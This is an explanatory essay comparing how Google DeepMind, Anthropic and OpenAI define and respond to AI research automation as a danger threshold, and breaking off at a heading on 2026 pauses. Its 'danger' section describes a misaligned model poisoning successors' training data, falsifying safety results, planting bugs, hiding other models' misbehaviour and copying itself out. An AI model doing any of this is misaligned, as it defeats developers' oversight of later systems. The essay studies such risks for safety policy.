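# Automated AI Research as Both a Danger Threshold and a Safety Resource

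## Why AI research automation counts as both a danger and a help

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, each regard it as a serious danger, and their published safety policies list it among the capabilities that call for their strongest safeguards. Each company also expects to rely on AI systems for much of the research that will keep later AI systems safe.

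### What AI researchers do, and how much of it AI does

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes engineering and research. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes the engineering as writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing training. The research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart.

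AI systems already do a large part of AI research. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude carries out well-specified experiments as well as skilled people do, or better. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Anthropic counts about 90% of the work as collaboration, in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. OpenAI has an automated "research intern", which *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026) describes as able to do well-defined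 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the goals. At Anthropic, their remaining advantage is mostly taste, which includes picking problems worth the effort, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach.

### Alignment research and safety frameworks

Capability research aims to make AI systems more able. Alignment research aims to make them pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Checking gets hard once a model's work exceeds its reviewers' abilities. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes one attempt to help reviewers, in which the company trained a model to criticize its own summaries. People who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms helped even with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.

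A project like that one consists of writing code, training models and running experiments, and so does most capability research. A system that can do one kind of work can therefore probably do much of the other, and this overlap causes almost all of the difficulties in this subject.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Examples include Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough hardware could use to run a copy. Others govern how a model is used, including internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model inside the company. Research automation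 happens inside the company, so a threshold for it can matter well before a model has any customers.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

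### The danger

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policymaking, describes the danger. Its account can be divided into three steps.

Faster progress leaves less time to adapt. An AI system that improves AI can also improve the system that makes the next round of improvements. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI called a runaway cycle of this kind an "intelligence explosion" and warned that a burst of gains could come too fast for people to anticipate and react. Nobody knows whether the cycle would run away. Clymer and colleagues call the mechanisms speculative, and the overall pace of any process depends on the parts that have not sped up. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.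 Even without an explosion, faster progress would be dangerous if new abilities arrived faster than developers could build and test safeguards for them, or faster than governments could respond. Clymer and colleagues call this adaptation lag. When they wrote, in April 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the models that companies were using internally for research.

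Stealing a model can let others catch up with its developer or overtake it. If the model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to build stronger systems without recruiting researchers. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), full automation could let any actor with adequate computing resources quickly reach capabilities beyond every other danger level on the company's list. The need for computing power limits which thieves could do this. The model might also copy itself out and go on improving elsewhere, which Clymer and colleagues treat as a second route to the same result. They are unsure that the spread of such systems would be bad on balance, since it could strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, but they still advise caution until society has shown that it can withstand the attacks these systems would make possible.

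A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, would have many chances to pass on or hide those goals if it trained and tested its successor. According to Clymer and colleagues, it could slip harmful goals into the training data it generates, falsify the results of safety experiments, put bugs in the code, or fail to report bad behaviour when judging other models. Anthropic concedes that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

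This last step makes research automation unusual in a safety framework. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous mainly if a bad actor uses it, but a model that does AI research could be dangerous even when its own developer uses it as intended. Faster research also leaves less time to notice the danger.

### The help

The argument for using automated AI research is that the skills that let an AI system do capability research should also let it do safety research, faster than people can.

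Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, gave an early version of the argument in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Leike's team had more promising projects than people to pursue them. An AI system that could do the work would let an organisation make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It would also benefit if judging an idea is easier than having it. Leike asked what the best of 100, or of 1,000,000, alignment ideas from a future language model would look like.

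Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that working out how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, which would have to be done quickly if AI progress is fast. Humans are slow and scarce, so the less time there is, the less adequate they are as the only source of safety research. Fast AI progress, the first step of the danger, is therefore also a reason to want AI's help.

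Some evidence suggests that the skills do carry over. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave Claude-powered agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment is therefore good evidence about well-posed problems with a score attached, but weaker evidence about the rest of alignment research, where finding a meaningful score is often the hard part.

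### From the 2022 plan to the 2024 thresholds

Leike's post dates from March 2022, and by August its idea had become company strategy. In OpenAI's alignment plan, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that they wanted models so well aligned that people could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research". Human researchers would then review the research instead of producing it. They hoped that a system with human-level ability in the relevant fields would be easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people. Under "Limitations" they admitted that even the weakest model able to contribute to alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless someone had already aligned it properly. If so, they wrote, OpenAI would not get much help from its own systems.

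In July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence. They gave themselves four years and pledged 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the plan was to train the automated researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

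The first safety frameworks followed within months. ARC Evals, which later became METR, helped Anthropic write the earliest, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect that September and named "autonomy and replication" as a source of catastrophic risk. It mentioned AI research only near the end, in an early guess that a future danger level might involve a model whose weights would massively boost a malicious AI development programme.

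OpenAI's framework came in December and was more definite. It rated each model's autonomy on a four-step scale. The top level, "critical", included the ability to conduct AI research fully autonomously and the ability to survive and copy itself in the wild. Its example of such research was finding and validating, without help, a way to train models with half the computing power. OpenAI would continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or lower with safeguards in place.

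Within six months, OpenAI had announced a goal and set a stopping threshold at nearly the same level of capability. Strictly speaking, the two were compatible, because an automated human-level alignment researcher need not be able to conduct AI research with full autonomy, and good safeguards could lower a model's score. But the gap between the goal and the threshold was small, and it depended on safeguards that did not yet exist.

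Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, set two levels for machine learning research. A model would reach the lower level if its wide use could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading lab, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It would reach the upper level if it could automate the whole process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. That October, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the company's early guess with a threshold. A model would cross it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's stated reason was that advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address the risks, which is the first step of the danger.

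### Where the tension lies

A company that lists a capability as dangerous and then plans to use it is not yet contradicting itself. Hospitals restrict and record the use of morphine and radiation because they are dangerous, and keep using them because they work. Anthropic made a related comparison in 2023, when it modelled its safety levels loosely on American biosafety standards for handling dangerous biological materials and said that its goal was to enable the safe use of powerful models, not to prohibit them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that self-improvement capabilities could unlock helpful capabilities faster and could also create new challenges for human control. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, uses the ordinary term for such capabilities, "dual-use".

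The comparison with a locked drug cabinet fails if the safeguards depend on the capability they are meant to guard, because the lock works without the drug. If a developer can tell whether a model is sabotaging its successors only by relying on research that the same model did, the safeguard is only as trustworthy as the model the developer is trying to check. Timing can also be a problem if the safeguards must be ready before a model crosses the threshold, but only a model past the threshold could invent them.

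Some uses of AI in safety work avoid this circularity. For example, a developer might check a new model with an older, weaker one that it has independent grounds to trust. Clymer and colleagues would let a developer use AI systems to judge safety evidence, but only if it had a compelling reason to trust those systems. This approach would fail if no model were both capable enough to help and safe enough to use, a possible limitation that OpenAI admitted in 2022.

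The comparison also fails if using the capability brings the danger forward by more than it brings protection forward. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous systems are ten years away and the safety research needed to handle them will take twelve. Automation cuts the research to six years but also brings dangerous systems to within three. The shortfall has grown from two years to three, even though safety research is going twice as fast. The research has to finish before the dangerous systems arrive, and a developer can't tell whether it will from the speed of its safety team alone.

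Leike saw this problem in the original post. Day-to-day empirical alignment research looks much like machine learning research, so a system that speeds up alignment research may be very similar to one that speeds up machine learning research more. Leike answered that machine learning research will probably be automated anyway, limited mostly by how capable the models are, and that work on an automated alignment researcher would then make no difference to the overall rate of progress. An early outside critique, *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, found this answer confusing. Even if Leike is right that the plan would not cause the speed-up, that doesn't show that the protection will come before the danger.

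OpenAI now seems to accept this. ABC News reported that in September 2026 the company wrote that AI systems which improve themselves can help with alignment, but that this does not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. Even a developer that avoids the circularity completely, by using safeguards that people design and run, could find that those safeguards arrive too late.

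## What would trigger the danger threshold in each policy

A developer can have its safeguards ready in time only if it has decided what it is preparing for. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined when they would consider AI research automation dangerous, and their definitions differ more than their similar language suggests. Some are substitution tests, which a model meets if it could replace a given group of human researchers at a given cost. Others are speed tests, which a model meets if AI has sped up AI progress by a given amount. A model could meet one kind of test without meeting the other. It could greatly speed up research without being able to replace the researchers, or it could replace a team whose work wasn't limiting progress without speeding up research much.

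### The definitions in force

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, sets two thresholds. A model reaches the "acceleration" level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the "automation" level if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, for about the same total cost.

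The company has changed both levels since 2024. Its first framework gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration, while the current one gives no figure. In 2024 a model only had to be capable of speeding up research if widely used, but now people must have used it and progress must have sped up. The automation level has become easier to reach on cost, because a model can now cost about as much as the people who do the work, rather than a fraction as much.

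Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows, more than from any single model. That seems right, but it makes the threshold harder to apply, because the company assigns levels to models. If five models and a lot of ordinary software speed up research together, it isn't obvious which model has reached the level.

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic has a single threshold, which its models can cross in two ways. In principle the threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it considers this field easier to assess than the others and thinks faster AI research could bring on the other threats very quickly.

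The first way to cross the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

The second way is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". AI capabilities as a whole must be improving at double the baseline rate, or Anthropic must expect them to. Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, is a substantial cause of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

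The word "plausible" sets a low bar, since Anthropic wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the doubling. The condition about further acceleration is more demanding, because a doubling that then levelled off would probably not meet it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets two levels for a category it calls "AI self-improvement". A model is "High" if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This test measures how much the model helps researchers, so a model can meet it without replacing anyone or speeding up progress by a set amount.

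OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical" if it can recursively improve itself, which the company equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The first is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is that the model brings about a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models, as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the shorter time.

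These two levels may not last much longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had concluded in August that the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI kept using the framework in the meantime, and in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. By the end of September, it was working on a framework for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk), according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

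All three companies measure AI against their own staff, which makes the substitution tests harder to meet as models improve. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a researcher's job there is increasingly whatever the models can't yet do. A model that could have replaced every Anthropic researcher as they worked in 2023 might not be able to replace the same people today. OpenAI's levels partly avoid this problem because the company compares both the help its researchers get and the pace of progress with 2024.

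The policies also treat cost differently. A model that could do the work of all the researchers at a company at four times the price would cross Anthropic's threshold. It would probably not reach Google DeepMind's automation level, which requires roughly comparable costs. OpenAI sets no cost condition, so a superhuman research agent would count as Critical however expensive it was to run.

### Why doubling the rate turns 9 into 81

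Anthropic's speed test refers to doubling the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines in a footnote as making as much progress in one year as a developer would have made in two years at the baseline.

In the footnote's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year. Together, these gains produce a ninefold "effective scaleup", meaning the new model is about as good as one trained by the old methods on nine times the computing power. Two such years produce an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), so a developer that achieves this in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

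Doubling a baseline rate of 9-fold per year produces an 81-fold scale-up in one year, not an 18-fold one, because progress of this kind compounds. After *t* years, the total scale-up is 9^*t* at the baseline rate and 9^(2*t*), or 81^*t*, at double the rate. A developer at the baseline rate would reach an 18-fold scale-up in about 16 months, so reaching it in 12 means going only about a third faster.

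In this example, automated research might improve only the algorithms, while computing power keeps growing threefold a year. The algorithms would then have to become 27 times as efficient in a single year to reach the 81-fold total. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress, so AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of progress overall. Google DeepMind also gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as its example in 2024, so with Anthropic's illustrative numbers, the two companies were describing the same amount of acceleration.

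Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. If every researcher could design twice as many experiments but the company had no more computing power to run them, progress would be less than twice as fast. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had made its researchers twice as productive and still be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

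The numbers 9 and 81 are only an illustration. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic roughly estimated the real average for 2018 to 2024. Computing power for training the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run added another factor of 3, which Anthropic called an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these give about 35. Anthropic rounded the square of that, 1,225, to about 1,000.

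Squaring the baseline also magnifies any error in it. If the true average had been 25 instead of 35, a doubled rate would have meant a scale-up of 625 a year. A developer that measured a scale-up of 800 would have crossed the threshold under one estimate but not the other, only because of an informal guess about one of the three factors.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold more often than the other two companies, and has usually given reasons. In March 2025 it split its 2024 threshold into two levels, which the May version of the policy calls AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. The first was the entry-level researcher test. The second was dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year. Anthropic also had an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight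 hours. Showing that a model was below this checkpoint was enough for Anthropic to rule out both levels.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced both levels, including the entry-level researcher, with a single speed test. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if it determined that a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy updates page that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

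The timing looks bad, because the company dropped a threshold just as its models were getting close to it. There is still a case for replacing a test that staff can settle only by subjective judgement. But it matters more whether the new test would catch the same dangers, and doubling worldwide progress is a much higher bar than matching an entry-level researcher.

Version 3.1 followed in April. According to Anthropic, readers had noticed that the February wording could refer to a model doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the first. The new version also brought back a substitution test, this time for the company's entire research staff.

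Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but its changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the new definition of the threshold. The changelog is more accurate. Besides the substitution test, version 3.1 introduced a new baseline. Anthropic would compare progress with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly, rather than with a fixed period in the past. It also added the condition that automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. This last change closed a gap, because under the 2025 definition a burst of spending on computing power could have met the speed test with no help from AI.

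The new baseline left it unclear whether Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if progress were steady, or even slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters, but Anthropic revised the threshold again in July because this case had come up in discussion.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fastest progress before AI began to contribute was ninefold a year. Computing power has since become scarce, and progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but with it stays at ninefold. Nine is three squared, so one year of progress with AI equals two years without it, which meets the April version's doubling condition. An outside observer would see no change, because the scale-up is still ninefold a year.

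Anthropic decided that this should not count. It reasoned that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue instead of accelerating. Version 3.4 therefore added the second baseline, the fastest extended progress observed without significant help from AI. In the example, progress would now have to reach 81-fold a year. Anthropic also made the threshold harder to cross by requiring that further acceleration seem "likely", whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" lead there.

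This is reasonable if the purpose is to catch the start of a runaway cycle. Anthropic says it aims to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that it has found this hard to turn into a workable test. But there are other dangers. In the example, AI is responsible for half of all progress, so it must be doing much of the research, and a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere with its successors even though the pace is unremarkable. Anthropic covers this danger with a separate threshold, for AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Readers therefore need to check both thresholds to know whether the company regards its research models as dangerous.

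### Signals before the danger and after it

OpenAI labels its two Critical indicators "leading" (an ability identified before it has had its effect) and "lagging" (the effect itself). The same distinction is useful for the other policies.

Google DeepMind's acceleration level is a lagging indicator because it requires progress to have already sped up. Its automation level is a leading indicator because a model only has to be capable of doing the work, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Anthropic's substitution test is a leading indicator for the same reason. Anthropic's speed test can be either, because the company counts both observed and expected doublings.

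However, substitution tests do not always give the earlier warning. People may keep doing a small but necessary part of research, such as choosing which problems to work on, long after AI has taken over the rest. The pace of progress could then double well before AI could replace the whole staff. Anthropic's threshold allows for this because meeting either test is enough to cross it.

One objection to OpenAI's lagging indicator is that it would be triggered only after years' worth of progress, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. OpenAI doesn't define "several months", but three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months of progress, and six months would bring two and a half years. With a new generation every four weeks, OpenAI would have gone through three to six generations of models, each of which could have helped build the next, before it could say that the pace had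 lasted.

A company that ran at four times the 2024 pace for a whole year would make four years of progress in that year without triggering OpenAI's indicator, which requires a fivefold pace. Fivefold is also far above the doubling that Anthropic requires. OpenAI does not measure progress in effective scale-up, but if the baseline were ninefold a year, five years of progress in one year would mean a scale-up of 9^5, or about 59,000, compared with 9^2, or 81, for two years of progress.

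OpenAI's framework partly answers this objection. The lagging indicator is only a backstop, and a model should reach Critical when it can act as a superhuman research agent, before the months of accelerated progress begin. The High level is supposed to come earlier still, and OpenAI describes it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. OpenAI says that by then it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security required at Critical.

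The reply depends on the leading indicator, which is very vague. OpenAI doesn't specify which parts of research the agent must be superhuman at, or whether it must beat the average researcher or the best one. Such an agent may also never exist. If speed and numbers can make up for a lack of brilliance, as Leike argued in 2022, thousands of merely competent AI researchers might push a company to four times its old pace without any one of them being superhuman. Then the model would never become Critical under either indicator, and the High level would be the only warning.

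Lagging indicators are still useful because they measure what people are worried about, whereas a model might do very well on tests of research skill without changing the pace of progress. OpenAI's indicator is flawed mainly because the number is so high and the pace has to last so long. Counting expected acceleration, as Anthropic does, would help with the second problem, but OpenAI would then be relying on its own forecast, and it has commercial reasons to forecast that the threshold is still some way off.

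Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" a little below each of its main levels, to flag models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. In principle, this makes up for the acceleration level being worded in the past tense. But if a model sets off the alert and the company judges that the model is still far from the level itself, the company may respond by moving the alert threshold.

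### Three imagined models

Three hypothetical models show how much a danger threshold depends on its wording. The first makes AI progress twice as fast as it has ever been, but people still do an essential part of every project. The second can replace every alignment researcher at the company at a lower cost, but can't do the work of any capability team. The third can replace one capability team, also at a lower cost, but the pace of progress stays the same, perhaps because the company was already short of computing power.

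| Threshold | Doubles the pace | Replaces all alignment researchers only | Replaces one capability team, same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Not crossed | Not crossed | Depends on the meaning of "any team" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Crossed, if more acceleration seems likely | Not crossed | Not crossed |
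| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly crossed | Unclear | Probably not crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not crossed | Unclear | Probably not crossed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Crossed | Almost certainly crossed | Almost certainly crossed |

The companies disagree most clearly about the model that doubles the pace of progress. Under Anthropic's policy, it would cross the threshold if the trend looked likely to steepen. It would probably cross Google DeepMind's threshold too, since it is hard to read "substantially" in a way that excludes a doubling. OpenAI would almost certainly rate the model High. Giving every researcher a capable engineer would roughly double the workforce but might not double progress, so a model that does double progress probably provides at least that much help. But it would fall far short of Critical, because a doubling is much less than a fivefold speed-up and the model can't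 do the whole job by itself.

The model that replaces only alignment researchers is close to what OpenAI wanted to build in 2023. It doesn't reach Google DeepMind's automation level, which counts only teams that work on improving capabilities. It doesn't meet Anthropic's substitution test either, because the capability researchers are still needed. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. A model that outperforms every alignment researcher might well be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", since OpenAI doesn't specify what the agent has to research. But the agent is supposed to be a sign of fully automated AI research, and humans still do half of the research here. The High level is also unclear. The model gives some researchers far more than an assistant's help and others none, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether the extra help for some can make up for the lack of help for others.

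A developer can automate its safety research without going near the danger thresholds at Google DeepMind or Anthropic only if its model is unable to do capability research. The substitution tests concern what a model can do, so a company that assigns a general research model only to alignment work may still have crossed the threshold. Alignment and capability research use much the same skills, so a company that finds it can replace all its alignment researchers has good reason to check whether it could also replace its capability researchers. Even a model that could do only alignment research might count as dangerous on other grounds, because it would produce much of the evidence about whether later models are safe. Anthropic's sabotage threshold explicitly mentions AI systems that have the opportunity to manipulate such evidence.

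Whether the model that replaces a single capability team reaches Google DeepMind's automation level depends on what "any team" means. If a chess player can beat any member of a club, we normally take this to mean every member. On this reading, the model would have to be able to replace whichever capability team the company chose, so replacing one is not enough. But "any team" can also mean "at least one team", as in "if any team finishes early, tell me", and then the model has reached the level. Google DeepMind more likely intends the stricter reading, because it justifies the level by the worry that someone with such a model could quickly reach much more powerful capabilities, and a model that replaces one team without changing the pace gives little reason for that worry. Still, this is the company's highest level for AI research, and it could easily write "every team" if that is what it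 means.

Anthropic's current threshold clearly excludes this model, because most of the research staff are still needed and progress hasn't sped up. Its 2025 policy would almost certainly have included it, because a model that can do the work of a whole capability team can presumably do the work of an entry-level researcher on that team. The same reasoning applies to the model that replaces the alignment researchers. So the 2025 thresholds would probably have covered all three imagined models, while the 2026 threshold covers one.

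The later threshold may be better at identifying a runaway cycle, but it doesn't provide the early warning that the entry-level test was meant to give, while people were still doing most of the research. Anthropic seems aware of this. Alongside the July definition, it says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. It said the same in February, when it removed the entry-level test.

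## What crossing the threshold obliges each developer to do

A late threshold would matter less if developers had to stop when they crossed it. Only OpenAI commits to halt unconditionally on crossing its threshold for AI research, and the halt can end sooner than a quick reading suggests. Google DeepMind asks for stronger security and a safety case. Anthropic promises a programme of safety work and would delay development only in certain circumstances.

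### Google DeepMind's security levels and safety cases

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its thresholds, using a scale from RAND, a research organisation. A higher level means that a developer can protect a model's weights from more capable attackers. For the acceleration threshold, Google recommends level 3, which may include preventing any one employee from accessing the weights alone. For the automation threshold, it recommends level 4, which may also include isolating the weights and strengthening the data centres. It recommends only an enhanced version of level 2 for its weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds, so the company apparently thinks that a model able to automate AI research is the most important to protect from theft.

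The company can also go ahead without the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for another reason, such as matching the security that other developers give similar models. This is a weak test, since several developers could each point to the others and all stay below level 4. Google DeepMind argues that strong security can slow innovation and does little for society unless the whole field adopts it. That is a fair point about theft, because a thief can target the least protected company. It is less convincing about a model that might copy itself out, because securing its own model reduces a company's risk whatever its competitors do.

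Google DeepMind also requires a safety case. Staff choose safeguards, such as monitoring the model or limiting what it can access, then test them and argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company says "the appropriate governance function" must accept the argument before outsiders get the model and before any "high-risk internal deployment". In describing its governance, the company mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't identify a person or committee that makes the final decision. For its misuse thresholds, the company requires a safety case only before external release.

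However, the company does not require a safety case for "further development". Once a model has reached either research threshold, adequate security is the only condition for continuing to train it. This distinction between use and development is awkward in a company where AI does most of the research, because using a model internally and developing its successor are then the same activity. The older model needs a safety case if the company considers the work high-risk, but the successor doesn't need one yet.

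Google DeepMind also has a lower threshold that may trigger some safeguards earlier. It applies when a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from internal use, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model could reach this threshold long before it could replace a research team. Here too, the company exempts further development.

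### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic's table of thresholds has two columns of safeguards. One lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry column on its own. Before February 2026, its policy was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did.

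Under the industry column's standard for automated research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, including a team backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about RAND's level 4, which Google DeepMind also recommends for automation. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

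The column of company plans mostly lists projects. Anthropic will complete "moonshot" research on security, log and analyse its AI development, and assess Claude's alignment systematically. It will build an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme can. It will also publish Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks its models pose, and have at least one independent expert review them. Anthropic could do all of this and still fall short of the industry standard, for example if it finished its security research and still couldn't keep out a determined state.

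Whether Anthropic has to delay depends on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a long enough delay would use up that lead.

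Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would probably be hardest to sustain in such a race, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but has not promised to.

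Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development may continue. If their case relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must also approve the report. This is a sensible check, because almost any company in a race could make that claim.

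Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can keep using the model in the meantime.

### What OpenAI's clause halts, and until when

At its High level for self-improvement, OpenAI specifically requires only security controls that meet its High standard. At the same level for cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Omitting these for self-improvement is odd, since AI research happens inside the company. OpenAI partly fills the gap elsewhere in the framework, where it addresses models that can act for long periods without direction. There it proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any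 model that is High in at least one category.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, this clause would let OpenAI resume development once it had written down those safeguards and controls, even if it had not put them in place.

But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from a Critical model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must therefore stop until the standard exists, and can then continue only with those safeguards in place. This is stricter than the halt clause alone. Still, OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. If it finishes the standard before any model becomes Critical, the halt never begins. OpenAI seems to have hoped for this, because it wrote in 2025 that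 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

It is also unclear what "further development" covers. On a narrow reading, OpenAI would stop training the model that had crossed the threshold but could still use it to build a different one. That would defeat the purpose, because the threshold is about models improving AI. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since the heading over its rules for Critical models refers to "internal use and further development". OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding "internal use" to the halt clause.

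The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has left itself some room to respond to a race. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain better protected than the other developer.

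### Two pauses in 2026

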